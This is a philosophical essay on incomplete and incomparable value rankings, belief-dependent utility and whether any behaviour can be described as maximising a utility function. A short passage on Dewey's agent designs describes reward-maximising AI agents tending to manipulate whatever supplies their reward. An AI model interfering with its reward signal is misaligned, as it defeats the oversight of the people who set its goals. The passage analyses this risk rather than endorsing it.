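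John Broome explains the same cases by vagueness. His example, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, is the relation "redder than". In a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple, pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple definitely is not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. One way to analyse this is to treat a vague word as having a set of precise meanings, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On Broome's view, "better" behaves like "redder". On some sharpenings the hall is better than the ruin, on others it is worse, and nothing in our use of the word determines which sharpening is correct.

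Broome once supported this view with a principle that would leave no room for any other kind of incomparability. It says that if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better than A. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and cares about no other difference in size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

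Broome's newer argument concerns gradual change. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother. Suppose the journey to England becomes steadily safer. If "better" is vague, more and more ways of making it precise rank going above staying, so the standing of going improves by degrees. If the two options are incomparable for reasons other than vagueness, every journey in the middle range has the same standing, since it is definitely neither better nor worse than staying. Broome admits that the argument is inconclusive, because a theorist might account for degrees in some other way.

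Chang has conceded that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she thinks that hard cases do not feel like vague ones once somebody has tried to settle them. If we stipulate that a man with thinning hair counts as bald, there is nothing left to find out. She would say that if the committee stipulated that the hall counts as better, the substantive question of how it compares with the ruin would remain open. Broome's account is simpler, since "better" is surely vague in some cases anyway, while parity requires an additional relation. Neither consideration seems strong enough to decide between the two accounts.

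The accounts differ on whether the ranking can be written as numbers. If the committee is merely ignorant, its values have a numerical representation that it has not found. If "better" is vague and each sharpening gives a complete, transitive ranking, then each sharpening has its own numbers, but no particular set of numbers is definitely right. If the hall and the ruin are on a par, or cannot be compared at all, no real-valued utility function represents the ranking. Some philosophers, however, hold that concepts or natural language rule out incomparability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) among them. One argument is that, of any two things, one must be at least as beautiful, tall or good as the other, and that the same holds for every other comparative.

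### Choosing without a best option

The new committee still has to choose, because if it puts off the decision, the building stays a ruin, which is one of the options. The economist Sen pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

An option is greatest if it is at least as good as every option available, and maximal if no available option is better than it. In a complete ranking, the greatest and maximal options are the same. When the committee must choose between the hall and the ruin, neither is greatest, because neither is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal. Sen called choosing a greatest option "optimisation" and choosing a maximal one "maximisation", so maximisation in his sense does not require a function.

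His account covers gaps in a ranking that have different causes. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* calls incompleteness tentative when the chooser has not yet settled how two options compare, and assertive when the chooser denies that they are comparable. More time might close the tentative gap of a committee still waiting for a surveyor's report, but it will not close the assertive gap of the committee that has discussed the church for months.

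If consequentialism required a greatest option, one at least as good as every other, the committee would act wrongly whatever it did. Brown argues that this would be a mistake. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain, meaning a sight second to none, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later learn that no sight in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral, but that the cathedral is not at least as impressive as Stonehenge. He has still kept his promise, and if you ask why he didn't take you to Stonehenge, he can answer that it is not more impressive.

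Brown draws from this the general principle that if something is not one of the best, then something else is better than it. An option that nothing beats is therefore one of the best, and consequentialism should not forbid choosing it. This is a persuasive argument that the choice is permitted, but it does not show that the committee has a reason to choose the hall *rather than* the ruin, and some philosophers think a justified choice needs such a reason. Chang holds that comparing the options can justify the choice only if some positive relation, such as parity, holds between them.

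Designers of automated decision systems face a similar problem. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single utility function, and considers objectives that leave some outcomes unranked. He lists ways for such a system to act when its objective does not rank the options, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, and searching for a clearly better option, but describes none of them as ideal. He also lists treating the unranked options as equally good. This works for one pair but cannot be applied to every pair at once, because if the ruin were exactly as good as the hall with the new chairs and exactly as good as the hall without them, the hall would be no better with the chairs than without.

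Eckersley also proves that if a set of principles produces a cycle, leaving just one comparison open cannot remove the cycle. Under the two-out-of-three rule, for example, if the committee withdraws only its verdict that the flats beat the hall, the other two verdicts (hall over ruin, ruin over flats) still imply, by transitivity, that the hall is better than the flats. To leave that comparison open, the committee must withdraw another verdict as well.

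### One function or two

Let *a+* stand for the hall with the new chairs, *a* for the hall without them, and *b* for the ruin. Option *a+* is better than *a*, and *b* is incomparable with both. If the committee may choose any maximal option, it may choose either option from {*a*, *b*}, but only *a+* or *b* from {*a+*, *a*, *b*}, because *a+* is better than *a*.

No single function produces this pattern if the committee is permitted to choose exactly the options that score highest. Both options are permitted from {a, b}, so a and b would have the same score. But b is permitted from {a+, a, b} and a is not, so b would also have a higher score than a, which is a contradiction.

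Two functions can produce it:

| | a+ (hall with chairs) | a (hall) | b (ruin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second function | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Let "better" mean higher on both functions. Then a+ is better than a. The ruin is lower than both versions of the hall on the first function and higher than both on the second, so it is neither better nor worse than either. Suppose the committee consists of an organist and an archivist, whose values are represented by the first and second functions respectively, and it calls one plan better than another only when both members do. The committee then has an incomplete ranking, even though each member's ranking is complete. The two functions could equally represent two ways of making "better" precise for a single person.

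In some cases the functions correspond to something in the outcomes. Brown describes a theory on which an act is wrong only if some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose three acts would give two people well-being of (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second act is wrong when all three are available, because the first is better for one person and no worse for the other. When only the second and third are available, both are right. This is the same pattern as in the church example, with each person's well-being as one of the functions. Anyone who could measure well-being could check these scores without first knowing which acts the theory permits.

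Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) developed the theory of ranking lotteries with several utility functions. Suppose the scores in the table are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and one lottery is better than another when its expected utility is higher on both functions. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a and a 40 per cent chance of b has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on the first function and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 on the second. Since a+ scores 2 on both, it is better than the gamble, although it is incomparable with b. An incomplete ranking can therefore still determine some choices that involve risk.

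Allowing several functions also makes a representation easier to find. If we may use as many functions as there are outcomes, every transitive ranking can be represented, however incomplete it is. The function for each outcome *x* gives 1 to everything at least as good as *x* (including *x* itself) and 0 to everything else. If *a* is at least as good as *b*, transitivity ensures that *a* scores at least as high as *b* on every function. Conversely, if *a* scores at least as high as *b* on every function, then *a* scores 1 on the function for *b*, because *b* does, and so *a* is at least as good as *b*. These functions only restate the ranking, so we learn no more about the committee's values from them than we did from the counting scores.

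### Does this count as maximising?

A defender of a single scale could tell the committee to add the two functions. The totals are 4 for a+, 2 for a and 3 for b. An option with the highest total is always maximal, since any better option would have a higher total. This also holds for weighted totals, as long as both weights are positive. So the committee could always choose by a single number without ever picking an option that its incomplete ranking places below another available one.

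But the total settles comparisons that the ranking leaves open. A committee that follows it must choose the ruin over the hall without the chairs, and the hall over the ruin once the chairs are added. The £500 worth of chairs is then decisive, contrary to the third premise of the small-improvement argument. Following the total *completes* the ranking, and other weights would complete it differently. A committee that always acted on the total would be maximising, but one whose only rule was not to choose a when a+ was available would not have adopted those weights.

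A committee's ranking is also hard to infer from what it permits. Brown points out that if people may choose any maximal option, we can replace every case of equal goodness in a ranking with incomparability without changing what they may choose, because the permissions depend only on which options are better than which others. The pattern with a+, a and b shows that the ruin and the hall are not equally good, but no pattern of permissions could show that two different outcomes are equally good. Brown takes this as a reason not to define consequentialism in terms of maximal options and incomplete rankings.

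There is some reason to call the choice of a maximal option "maximising", since the committee will not accept a plan when a better one is available, and it applies a ranking fixed in advance. But the name then covers views that people usually contrast with maximising. On one version of satisficing, an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best alternative would. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the first two are right, since 80 per cent of 120 is 96. Brown notes that these are the maximal options of an incomplete ranking, on which one outcome is worse than another only if it contains less than 80 per cent as much well-being. Choosing 100 when 120 is available would therefore count as maximising.

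It is clearer to say that the committee chooses an unbeaten option, and to keep "maximise" for choosing the option that scores highest on a fixed function. Choosing an unbeaten plan is a demanding standard if the committee ranks nearly every pair of plans, although repeated choices between incomparable plans might still leave it with a worse plan than one it had turned down. The standard weakens as the committee finds more pairs incomparable, and if it finds every pair incomparable, any plan for the church meets the standard.

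## Evaluations that refer to themselves

So far the committee has evaluated buildings, graves and sums of money, which stay the same however it evaluates them. But people also rank their own preferences, hold principles that might do more good if nobody followed them, and value some results more when nobody expected them. The first two cases are compatible with an ordinary function of outcomes. Value that depends on expectations is harder to fit, because "maximise" then has two meanings, which can lead to different choices.

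### Ranking one's own rankings

Suppose the treasurer prefers the flats to the hall but wishes she cared less about money and preferred the hall. Harry Frankfurt discussed desires about desires, Richard Jeffrey discussed preferences among preferences, and Sen called a ranking of rankings a "meta-ranking".

This need not be circular, because the treasurer's first ranking applies to buildings and her meta-ranking applies to rankings of buildings. Three plans can be ranked in only thirteen ways, including ties, so if her meta-ranking is complete and transitive, she can number those rankings from worst to best. With infinitely many outcomes, a numerical representation may not exist. Even a countably infinite set has uncountably many rankings, so a meta-ranking of them could lack the markers that such a representation requires.

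She can also combine the two by ranking pairs, each made up of a building and her preference at the time. Say the hall scores 4 if she prefers the hall and 1 if she prefers the flats, while the flats score 3 if she prefers the hall and 2 if she prefers the flats. She now prefers the flats, so she does better to vote for them (2 rather than 1). If a season of concerts would change her preference, she does better still to buy the tickets and then vote for the hall (4). One function covers both decisions, but we can't tell from it whether her meta-ranking expresses her values better than her votes do.

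These descriptions cannot include every ranking. Two buildings can be ranked in three ways, counting a tie. That makes six pairs of a building and a ranking, and those pairs can be ranked in 4,683 ways. No set of two or more outcomes can contain a separate outcome for every ranking of that same set. An evaluator therefore has to stop adding rankings at some level, though this is unlikely to be a problem for the treasurer.

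### Evaluations that condemn their own use

A hedonist who thinks constantly about pleasure may get less of it than someone absorbed in gardening. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. Railton gives a similar example of a tennis player whose preoccupation with winning makes him win less. Derek Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if its own standards imply that people should come to believe a different theory.

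Vinding (2023), in *A Gödelesque argument against being a pure consequentialist*, gives tentative reasons to think that consequentialism is self-effacing. People have grounds to distrust someone who cannot seriously question their own moral view, and giving all weight to a single criterion may make a person's thinking rigid. Pretending to have other values would not help, because the rigidity would remain and the deception would cause its own harms.

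None of this makes the evaluation inconsistent. Suppose someone who believes only in consequentialism would produce 60 units of good over her life, because few people trust her, while someone who believes in keeping promises for their own sake would produce 80. The evaluation ranks the second life above the first, in the same way that it ranks any other pair of outcomes. Vinding also accepts that consequentialism could be valid even if people would bring about better outcomes by not being pure consequentialists.

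It matters whether the person is choosing between acts or between dispositions. Suppose the promise-keeper could one day do 5 more units of good by breaking a promise, but her disposition is firm, so she keeps the promise. Her disposition has the highest score of those available to her, but her act does not.

Vinding's main argument is that a pure consequentialist must be either inconsistent or dogmatic. If the view is consistent, someone who accepts no other values can never derive from it that it is false. The charge of dogmatism seems too quick, because people also abandon consistent views when a new argument or experience makes the starting point look less plausible. The argument also concerns how confident to be in an evaluation, and doesn't settle whether the evaluation can be written as a function.

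Ionescu (2025), in *The Consequentialist Judgment Paradox*, argues that self-reference leads consequentialism into contradiction. He imagines a judge who answers "moral" or "immoral", and a device that does something terrible if the answer is "moral" and something good if it is "immoral". Someone asks the judge whether it is moral to give a judgement at all. Answering "moral" causes harm, which makes giving the judgement wrong, while answering "immoral" does good, which makes giving it right. Ionescu concludes that consequentialism is contradictory or leaves some acts undecided, unless we ban such self-referential claims.

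But the two answers have definite values, say 0 for "moral" and 1 for "immoral". The best answer for the judge to give is therefore "immoral", even though it is false. Ionescu himself notes, when defending rule-based ethics from a similar charge, that a true sentence can be wrong to say, such as one telling a killer where the victim is. By the same distinction, a false sentence can be right to say, and the contradiction disappears. The judge still has no verdict that stays true once he has given it.

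### Value that depends on expectations

In traditional game theory, each outcome has a fixed utility for each person. Psychological game theory allows the utility to depend on people's beliefs as well. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a traveller who feels guilty if she lets a taxi driver down, and so tips exactly what she believes he expects. Her best tip changes with that belief, even though any given tip always leaves them both with the same amount of money.

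Let V(B, A) be the value of choosing B when the expected choice was A. The expectation may be the agent's own or somebody else's. Suppose it is accurate. If it could be wrong, there would be no puzzle, since the agent would respond to whatever people expected.

A choice is *stable* if nothing else would be better when people expect that choice. In symbols, *x* is stable if V(*x*, *x*) is at least as high as V(*y*, *x*) for every alternative *y*. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because *x* is a best response to people expecting *x*. The *best plan*, by contrast, is the choice with the highest value when people expect it and the agent carries it out, so it has the highest V(*x*, *x*).

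Three cases show how these ideas can come apart:

| | V(A, A) | V(B, A) | V(A, B) | V(B, B) | Stable choices | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise-seeker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | only an even mixture | an even mixture |
| Two stable choices | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | A and B (and an even mixture) | A |
| Conflict | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | B | A |

### The surprise-seeker

The first case comes from John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who founded psychological game theory in 1989. A woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both equally, and she enjoys surprising him. If he expects either one, she prefers to send the other, so neither choice is stable.

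Suppose he expects flowers with probability *q*, and her enjoyment is the average over what he expects. Sending flowers is worth *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 − *q*, and sending chocolates is worth *q*. These are equal only when *q* is one-half, so the only stable plan is to send each gift half the time. The plan is stable in a rather weak sense, because both gifts are then worth 0.5 and she has no reason to toss a coin instead of sending flowers, except that he would come to expect flowers if she always sent them.

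The 1989 paper concluded that nobody can analyse such a situation merely by changing the values of the gifts. Suppose flowers and chocolates each have a fixed value. One gift's value is at least as high as the other's, so always sending that gift is stable. Equal values would make an even mixture stable, but would also make both unmixed choices stable. No function of the gifts alone can therefore reproduce her pattern, in which the even mixture is stable and neither unmixed choice is.

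People who want to avoid disappointment can have the same problem. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model, disappointment grows with how far the money someone gets falls short of what they expected on average. Suppose a man can take £50 for certain or bet on a coin toss that pays £200 or nothing. He ignores the first £50 of any shortfall, but each further pound is as bad for him as losing £4. He will then prefer whichever option he doesn't plan to take. If he plans to take the £50, losing the bet wouldn't disappoint him, so the bet is worth its average of £100 and he prefers it. If he plans to bet, he expects £100 on average, so losing would be as bad as losing 4 × £50 = £200. He has a half chance of losing, which reduces the bet's value to £100 − £100 = £0. Taking the £50 still wouldn't disappoint him, so he prefers that.

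### Two stable choices

In the second case, someone who expects A gets 3 from A and 1 from B, and someone who expects B gets 2 from B and nothing from A. Each expectation is self-fulfilling. An even mixture is also stable, but only precariously, because A becomes the better choice as soon as its expected probability rises above one-half.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, found this pattern in ordinary shopping. In their model, a buyer cares about what she ends up with, and also about gains and losses compared with what she recently expected. Losses count for more than gains of the same size. Suppose she values a pair of shoes at $100, the price is $90, and each dollar of loss counts twice as much as a dollar of gain. Her utilities are:

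| | She expected to buy | She expected not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | 10 | −70 |
| She does not buy | −110 | 0 |

If she expected to buy and doesn't, she gains $90 but loses shoes worth $100, and the loss counts double, giving 90 − 200 = −110. If she expected not to buy and does, she gets the surplus of 10 plus a gain of 100, minus 180 for the doubled loss of $90, giving −70. Buying and not buying are therefore both stable. With these weights, both are stable at any price between about $67 and $150, so a buyer who expects to buy may pay $110 for shoes she values at $100.

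Kőszegi and Rabin call a stable plan a *personal equilibrium*, and the best such plan a *preferred personal equilibrium*. They prove that when the options and their results are certain, someone who follows the preferred equilibrium behaves exactly as if she maximised her consumption utility, the part of her utility that doesn't depend on gains and losses. Our buyer would then pay up to $100, and an ordinary function of outcomes would describe her correctly.

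This simplification fails when the price is uncertain. Suppose she is almost sure that the shoes will cost $60 and then finds an unexpected price. With the same weights, she will pay up to $120. If she had expected $30, she would pay only up to $110, because the higher price would feel like a bigger loss. So her reservation price depends on the price she expected as well as on the shoes and the money.

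Kőszegi and Rabin offer suggestive evidence for this. People often value an object more once they own it, but a field experiment by John List found this effect to be much smaller among experienced collectors of sports cards. Perhaps experienced collectors expect to part with cards they have just acquired, and so don't experience a sale as a loss. This fits the result, but the experiment did not measure what the collectors expected. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves call it extreme to assume that recent expectations fully determine what people count as a gain or a loss.

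### When the best plan is not stable

For the third case, suppose the committee can restore the church (A) or sell it (B). Donors will give if they expect the committee to restore it. With their money, restoring the church is worth 3 to the committee, but selling it and keeping the donations is worth 4. If the donors expect a sale, they give nothing, so restoration fails and is worth 0, while a sale is worth 2.

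If the donors expect restoration with probability *q*, restoring is worth 3*q* to the committee and selling is worth 2 + 2*q*. Selling is therefore better whatever the donors expect, and choosing at random between the two does not help. The donors know the committee well and can work this out, so they give nothing, and the committee sells for 2. A committee that everyone knew would restore the church would have got 3.

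The committee would do better if its charter prohibited a sale. Removing an option could not help if the committee were maximising an ordinary function of outcomes, because it never raises the highest score available. Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, finds the same effect in both puzzles. In Newcomb's paradox, God rewards a man according to what God expects him to choose. Adding an option that is better than the others whatever God expects leaves the man worse off, because it changes what God expects.

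The hangman's paradox concerns an executioner who wants to surprise a prisoner as much as possible. In a two-day version, the hanging must take place on Monday or Tuesday, and the amount of surprise is one minus the probability that the prisoner gives that morning to being hanged that day. A prisoner still alive on Tuesday knows he will be hanged that day, so waiting produces no surprise. The executioner therefore prefers Monday whenever the prisoner has any doubt about being hanged then. The prisoner can foresee this, so he expects Monday with certainty and the surprise is zero. If the executioner could commit to choosing the day by a coin toss, a Monday hanging would produce a surprise of one-half and a Tuesday hanging none, for an average of one-quarter. But as Geanakoplos says, the executioner cannot commit to a random schedule.

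A shopper can be caught in the same way. Suppose shoes worth $100 to her will either be free or cost $50, with equal chances. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, her only stable plan is to buy at either price. If losses count nine times as much as gains, that plan gives her an average consumption utility of 75, but comparing the two prices subtracts 100, leaving −25. Never buying, and never expecting to, would give her 0, but she cannot stick to that plan because she would accept the shoes if they were free.

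### Two senses of "maximise"

In the church case, either restoring or selling could count as the maximising choice. If the committee can decide what people will expect of it, it maximises V(*x*, *x*) and restores the church. If the expectation *e* is already in place, it maximises V(*x*, *e*) and sells. In *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (2010), a person's maximisation problem explicitly depends on whether she can still influence the expectation when she acts, so her plans can be inconsistent over time even if her preferences never change. A committee that evaluates everything by V may resolve in January to restore the church and vote in June to sell it.

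A preferred personal equilibrium is the best plan among those the agent would carry out, so it combines the two senses. It selects A in the case with two stable choices, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, but it cannot select A in the conflict case. To choose A there, the committee needs a charter, a contract or a firm disposition like the promise-keeper's.

Decision theorists have a related condition that does not require expectations to have value in themselves. Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if, roughly, it still looks best to someone who is certain of having made it. The certainty matters because having made the decision is evidence about the rest of the world, such as what a good predictor has already done.

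Philosophers also disagree about how far people can predict a choice while they are making it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn proposed limits on such predictions, and Gaifman's *Self Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice* (1999) derives them from a more general principle about cycles in reasoning. The shopping model largely avoids this difficulty, because its buyer compares the result with what she expected in the recent past. The donors avoid it too, because they predict someone else.

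### Writing the expectation into the outcome

A defender of ordinary maximising may reply that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. Flowers that surprise the man and flowers he expected are different outcomes. Including his expectation gives four outcomes rather than two, and V is an ordinary function of these four.

This reply is right about the ranking. The surprise-seeker's values are complete and transitive over the four outcomes, and the numbers 0, 1, 1 and 0 represent them. It is also right about each separate choice, since for any given expectation she picks the gift with the higher score. The reply has empirical content too, because somebody could ask the man what he expects before the parcel arrives and use V to predict what she sends. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report that researchers in many experiments do roughly this, asking participants about their beliefs and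 using the answers to predict behaviour. The 1989 impossibility claim still stands, because it concerns numbers assigned to the gifts alone.

But the woman can never choose among all four outcomes. If the man expects flowers, she can choose between expected flowers and surprising chocolates, and if he expects chocolates, she can choose between the other two. When he predicts her well, the pair she faces depends on what she is going to choose, and V does not determine which pair that is. If both choices are stable, V is consistent with her always choosing A and with her always choosing B. To predict her choice, we also need a rule for how his expectation forms.

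The defender could instead allow only outcomes in which the expectation is correct. For unmixed choices in the conflict case, these are (A, A), worth 3, and (B, B), worth 2, so maximising means choosing A. This is ordinary maximising again, and it correctly describes a committee whose charter prohibits a sale. But it is wrong about a committee that can sell after the donors have decided what to give, because that committee compares 0 with 2 and sells.

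## How any behaviour can be described as maximising

Once we counted the donors' expectations as part of the outcome, an ordinary function could represent values that no function of the buildings alone could. Mathematically, we can add still more to the outcome. If it includes everything the agent observes and does, we can write a function that the agent maximises, whatever the agent is like. This is Reading C, and its proof takes only a few lines.

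### The recipe

1. For every situation the agent could be in, write down what it would do there. A situation includes everything that has happened so far, so the agent may act differently on two otherwise identical Tuesdays. Call this list the record.
2. Consider every complete history, meaning every possible sequence of events and acts from beginning to end. Give a history a score of 1 if every act in it matches the record, and 0 if any act does not.
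3. Compare the agent's options. If it acts as it in fact does, the history scores 1, whatever else happens in the world. If it ever did anything else, the history would score 0.

The agent therefore always does what scores highest. This utility function is trivial, built from the behaviour itself. It ranks histories on only two levels, so the ranking is complete and transitive and can be represented numerically, however many histories there are.

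Even the two-out-of-three rule can be described as maximising. Its choices among the three buildings form a cycle, so no scores for the buildings alone can fit them. But "the hall, when the alternative was the ruin" and "the hall, when the alternative was the flats" are parts of different histories, so the first can score 1 and the second 0.

After a single departure from the record, every continuation scores 0, so the function no longer favours any act over another. A sum of separate scores for each act avoids this problem. The first act scores 1/2 if it matches the record, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Matching the record is then the best choice at every step, whatever happened before.

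### A coin and a rock

Suppose the committee leaves the decision to a coin, building the hall if it lands heads and selling for flats if it lands tails. The coin lands before the committee acts, so the toss is part of the situation. There are four possible histories:

| History | Score for a committee that obeys the coin | Score for a committee that always sells | Constant function |
|---|---|---|---|
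| Heads, hall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads, flats | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tails, hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, flats | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After heads, the obedient committee can bring about either of the first two histories, and it picks the one that scores 1. After tails, it does the same with the last two. In both cases it maximises the function in the second column.

A committee that chooses at random without any visible coin is slightly harder to include, because we cannot then record a single act. As with the flowers and chocolates, scores for the buildings alone cannot single out the random choice as best. We have to score the way the committee chooses, which the recipe also allows, giving 1 to choosing at random and 0 to choosing deliberately.

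A rock can be described as maximising without any such adjustment. It stays where it is until something moves it, so we give 1 to the histories in which it does that and 0 to those in which it leaps into the air. If leaping was never an option for the rock, then it has only one option in each situation, and that option has the highest score available. The same method covers a robot that does nothing but twitch, an example critics raise in response to the argument that sensible agents must maximise expected utility.

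The last column of the table shows an even quicker method, which is to use a constant function. Every act maximises a constant function, because no alternative scores higher. Brown uses one such function, the number of integers, to show that a definition of "the good" needs tightening. If "the good" meant anything that a person must maximise in order to act rightly, the number of integers would qualify, and so would the number of primes. He therefore requires that maximising the good also be sufficient for acting rightly. Constant functions fail this test, since wrong acts maximise them too. The recipe can still pass it if the record lists the right acts instead of the actual ones, because an agent then maximises the score exactly when it always acts rightly. Philosophers use a more careful version of this device to restate moral theories as theories about good outcomes.

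### The Texas sharpshooter

In the early 2010s, users of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued over whether this construction proves anything. One wrote that there was overwhelming evidence that no utility function reproduces human behaviour in all contexts. Another replied that a utility function can reproduce any behaviour. A third explained that such a function could assign 1 to every history of the universe in which people do what they actually do, and 0 to the rest. The third user added that this did not seem to be an answer.

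The critic named the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. He called it useless because it made no predictions, and compared it to a universal theory of physics that consists of labelling whatever happens "true" and whatever doesn't happen "false".

In a related exchange, a defender said that he was only giving a counterexample to the claim that no utility function fits human behaviour, by describing one that does. He agreed that people who only want to predict behaviour can probably do better without utility functions, but said that anyone who wants to help a person get what she wants has to model her as wanting something. He suggested starting with many candidate functions and giving simpler ones more weight. He thought sharpshooter functions would then count for little, because people mostly act for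 comprehensible purposes, and a function that mentions those purposes is shorter than a list of everything they do. The critic answered that people want many things, which sometimes conflict, and that the dispute was about whether each person has a single utility function.

The critic also objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, which a function whose only values are 0 and 1 cannot represent. A mixture of a better and a worse outcome must get a value in between. That is true of functions of lotteries, but the trivial function applies to complete histories. We can extend it to lotteries by giving each lottery its chance of producing a history that matches the record. An act with a 30 per cent chance of matching then has an expected utility of 0.3, and the resulting ranking of lotteries meets all the theorem's conditions.

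The objection is still instructive, because these intermediate values never affect what the agent does. The option the agent takes is always certain to match the record, so it never has to choose between 0.3 and 0.6. When the committee gave the ruin a utility of 0.7, it committed itself to a choice between two other plans. The trivial function satisfies the same conditions, but no one can use it to infer a choice that is not already in the record.

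Neither side made a mathematical mistake about the basic construction. The defender was right that the original claim was false if "utility function" means any function from histories to numbers, and the critic was right that the claim would have told us nothing about people even if it had been true. They still disagreed about whether a *simple* function fits human behaviour, which the construction doesn't help to settle.

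### A universal form as notation

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper on designing very capable artificial agents, contains the same construction. In its framework, the agent acts at each step and the environment returns an observation. A reward maximiser receives rewards in its observations and acts to get as much reward as it can. Dewey contrasted this with an "O-maximizer", which applies a utility function to whole histories of acts and observations and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

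He argued that reward maximisers have a characteristic pattern of behaviour, in that they will tend to manipulate whatever supplies the reward. It would have been convenient to prove something similar about O-maximizers, but he explained that this is impossible, because every agent can be written as one. Let A be any agent, and let A(*h*) be what it does after the past *h*. Define the utility function like this:

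U(history) = 1 if every act in the history is A(*h*) for the past *h* that came before it, and 0 otherwise.

An O-maximizer with this function behaves exactly as A does. Dewey called the construction trivial and did not present it as a discovery about agents. According to the abstract that Tyler (2011) posted to an online discussion group, the paper's main contribution was to examine "value-learners", agents that learn a utility function from experience. The universal form gave Dewey a common notation for designs of this kind, but he could not infer how an agent behaves from the fact that he could write it in that notation.

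Bill Hibbard, another researcher, argued that every O-maximizer is also a reward maximiser, since one can define the reward at the last step as the expected utility. The argument about manipulation would then apply to O-maximizers too. Dewey replied that a reward comes from the environment as part of what the agent observes, so one cannot create it by definition. This seems right. A reward signal is a measurable quantity, because an engineer could read it without knowing what the agent will do next, and an agent that maximises it has a reason to interfere with it. The number that U assigns to a history need not appear anywhere in the environment, so an O-maximizer may have no such signal to interfere with.

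Others disputed whether the construction yields a maximiser. One objection was that the new agent works out what A would do, labels that act 1, and does it, rather than assigning utilities to its options and then choosing the best. The labelling therefore doesn't affect its choice. A defender answered that the labelling is what makes it a utility maximiser, and that we can discard A once the new agent exists. The proof does need the labelling, but discarding A doesn't remove the need for its program, because calculating U for a history requires working out what A would have done at each step. The function therefore contains A's whole program in another form.

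### What is lost

The first loss is that the description excludes no behaviour. If the committee faces ten separate yes-or-no votes on the church, it could vote in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the recipe produces a different function for each. Learning that the committee maximises one of these functions therefore rules out none of them. But if each vote is on whether to accept an offer of money, and we learn that the committee maximises money, the only remaining possibility is that it accepts every offer.

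The second loss is that no choice can be a mistake. Adrian Piper's chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* illustrates this with a man called Sylvester, who wants to be a dentist, a poet and rich. He concludes that he would be happier overall as a rich dentist than as a poet, but then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice, which deeply troubles him.

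Someone who thinks that people always maximise might say that Sylvester's priorities must have changed, so that poetry now comes first. Piper objects that any act would then satisfy his priorities, since they would always change to match it. Or one might say that his pursuit of poetry isn't a genuine action, because he is only going through the motions. Piper replies that writing poetry and publishing a magazine are actions if anything is. Sylvester's own account, that he is sacrificing happiness for his poems, makes sense only if his behaviour can fall short of a standard. The trivial function gives his year of poetry a perfect score, as it would have given a year of dentistry. The treasurer who panicked and sold the church also gets a perfect score, even if she regretted the sale by the evening. A function based on what Sylvester or the treasurer would want on reflection could count these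 as mistakes, but finding out what they would want would require evidence other than the acts themselves.

The third loss is that nobody can write such a function down before knowing the behaviour. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *If it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility maximizer*, one reader asks whether all possible behaviour can be described as maximising some function. The reply is that it can, and that this is why it matters to specify the function beforehand. Researchers sometimes do this, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does. It compares language models' free choices with separately estimated utilities and finds that the largest models pick the highest-scoring option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

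The third loss has one exception. If we knew how an agent works, as we might with a short computer program, we could list what it would do in every situation and construct the function in advance. But our predictions would come from knowing how the agent works, and we could make them equally well without the function.

### Utility as a motive

People complained that utility was vacuous long before anyone wrote functions of complete histories. They were objecting to the idea that everyone always acts to get the most satisfaction. A woman who spends her savings on a stranger's operation looks like a counterexample. If she says she did it gladly, a defender of the idea can count her gladness as the satisfaction. If she says she hated it, the defender can suggest that she satisfied an unconscious desire, perhaps for punishment or moral superiority, which outweighed her conscious unhappiness.

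Piper argues that adding unconscious desires strengthens the charge of vacuity. There are no firm theoretical limits on when we may attribute an unconscious desire to someone, or on what it may be, so we can always find one that a self-destructive act satisfies. The problem is introducing the desire only after the act, to save the theory. Unconscious desires may still exist, and a psychologist who said in advance which one the woman had, and what else she would do because of it, could turn out to be wrong.

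One natural response is that the problem comes from treating utility as a mental state. We can't observe another person's motives directly, which would explain why we can attribute whatever motives we like. If utility is only a summary of what people choose, we can observe it. Economists moved in this direction with the idea of revealed preference, which treats what someone picks when she could have had something else as the evidence for her preferences.

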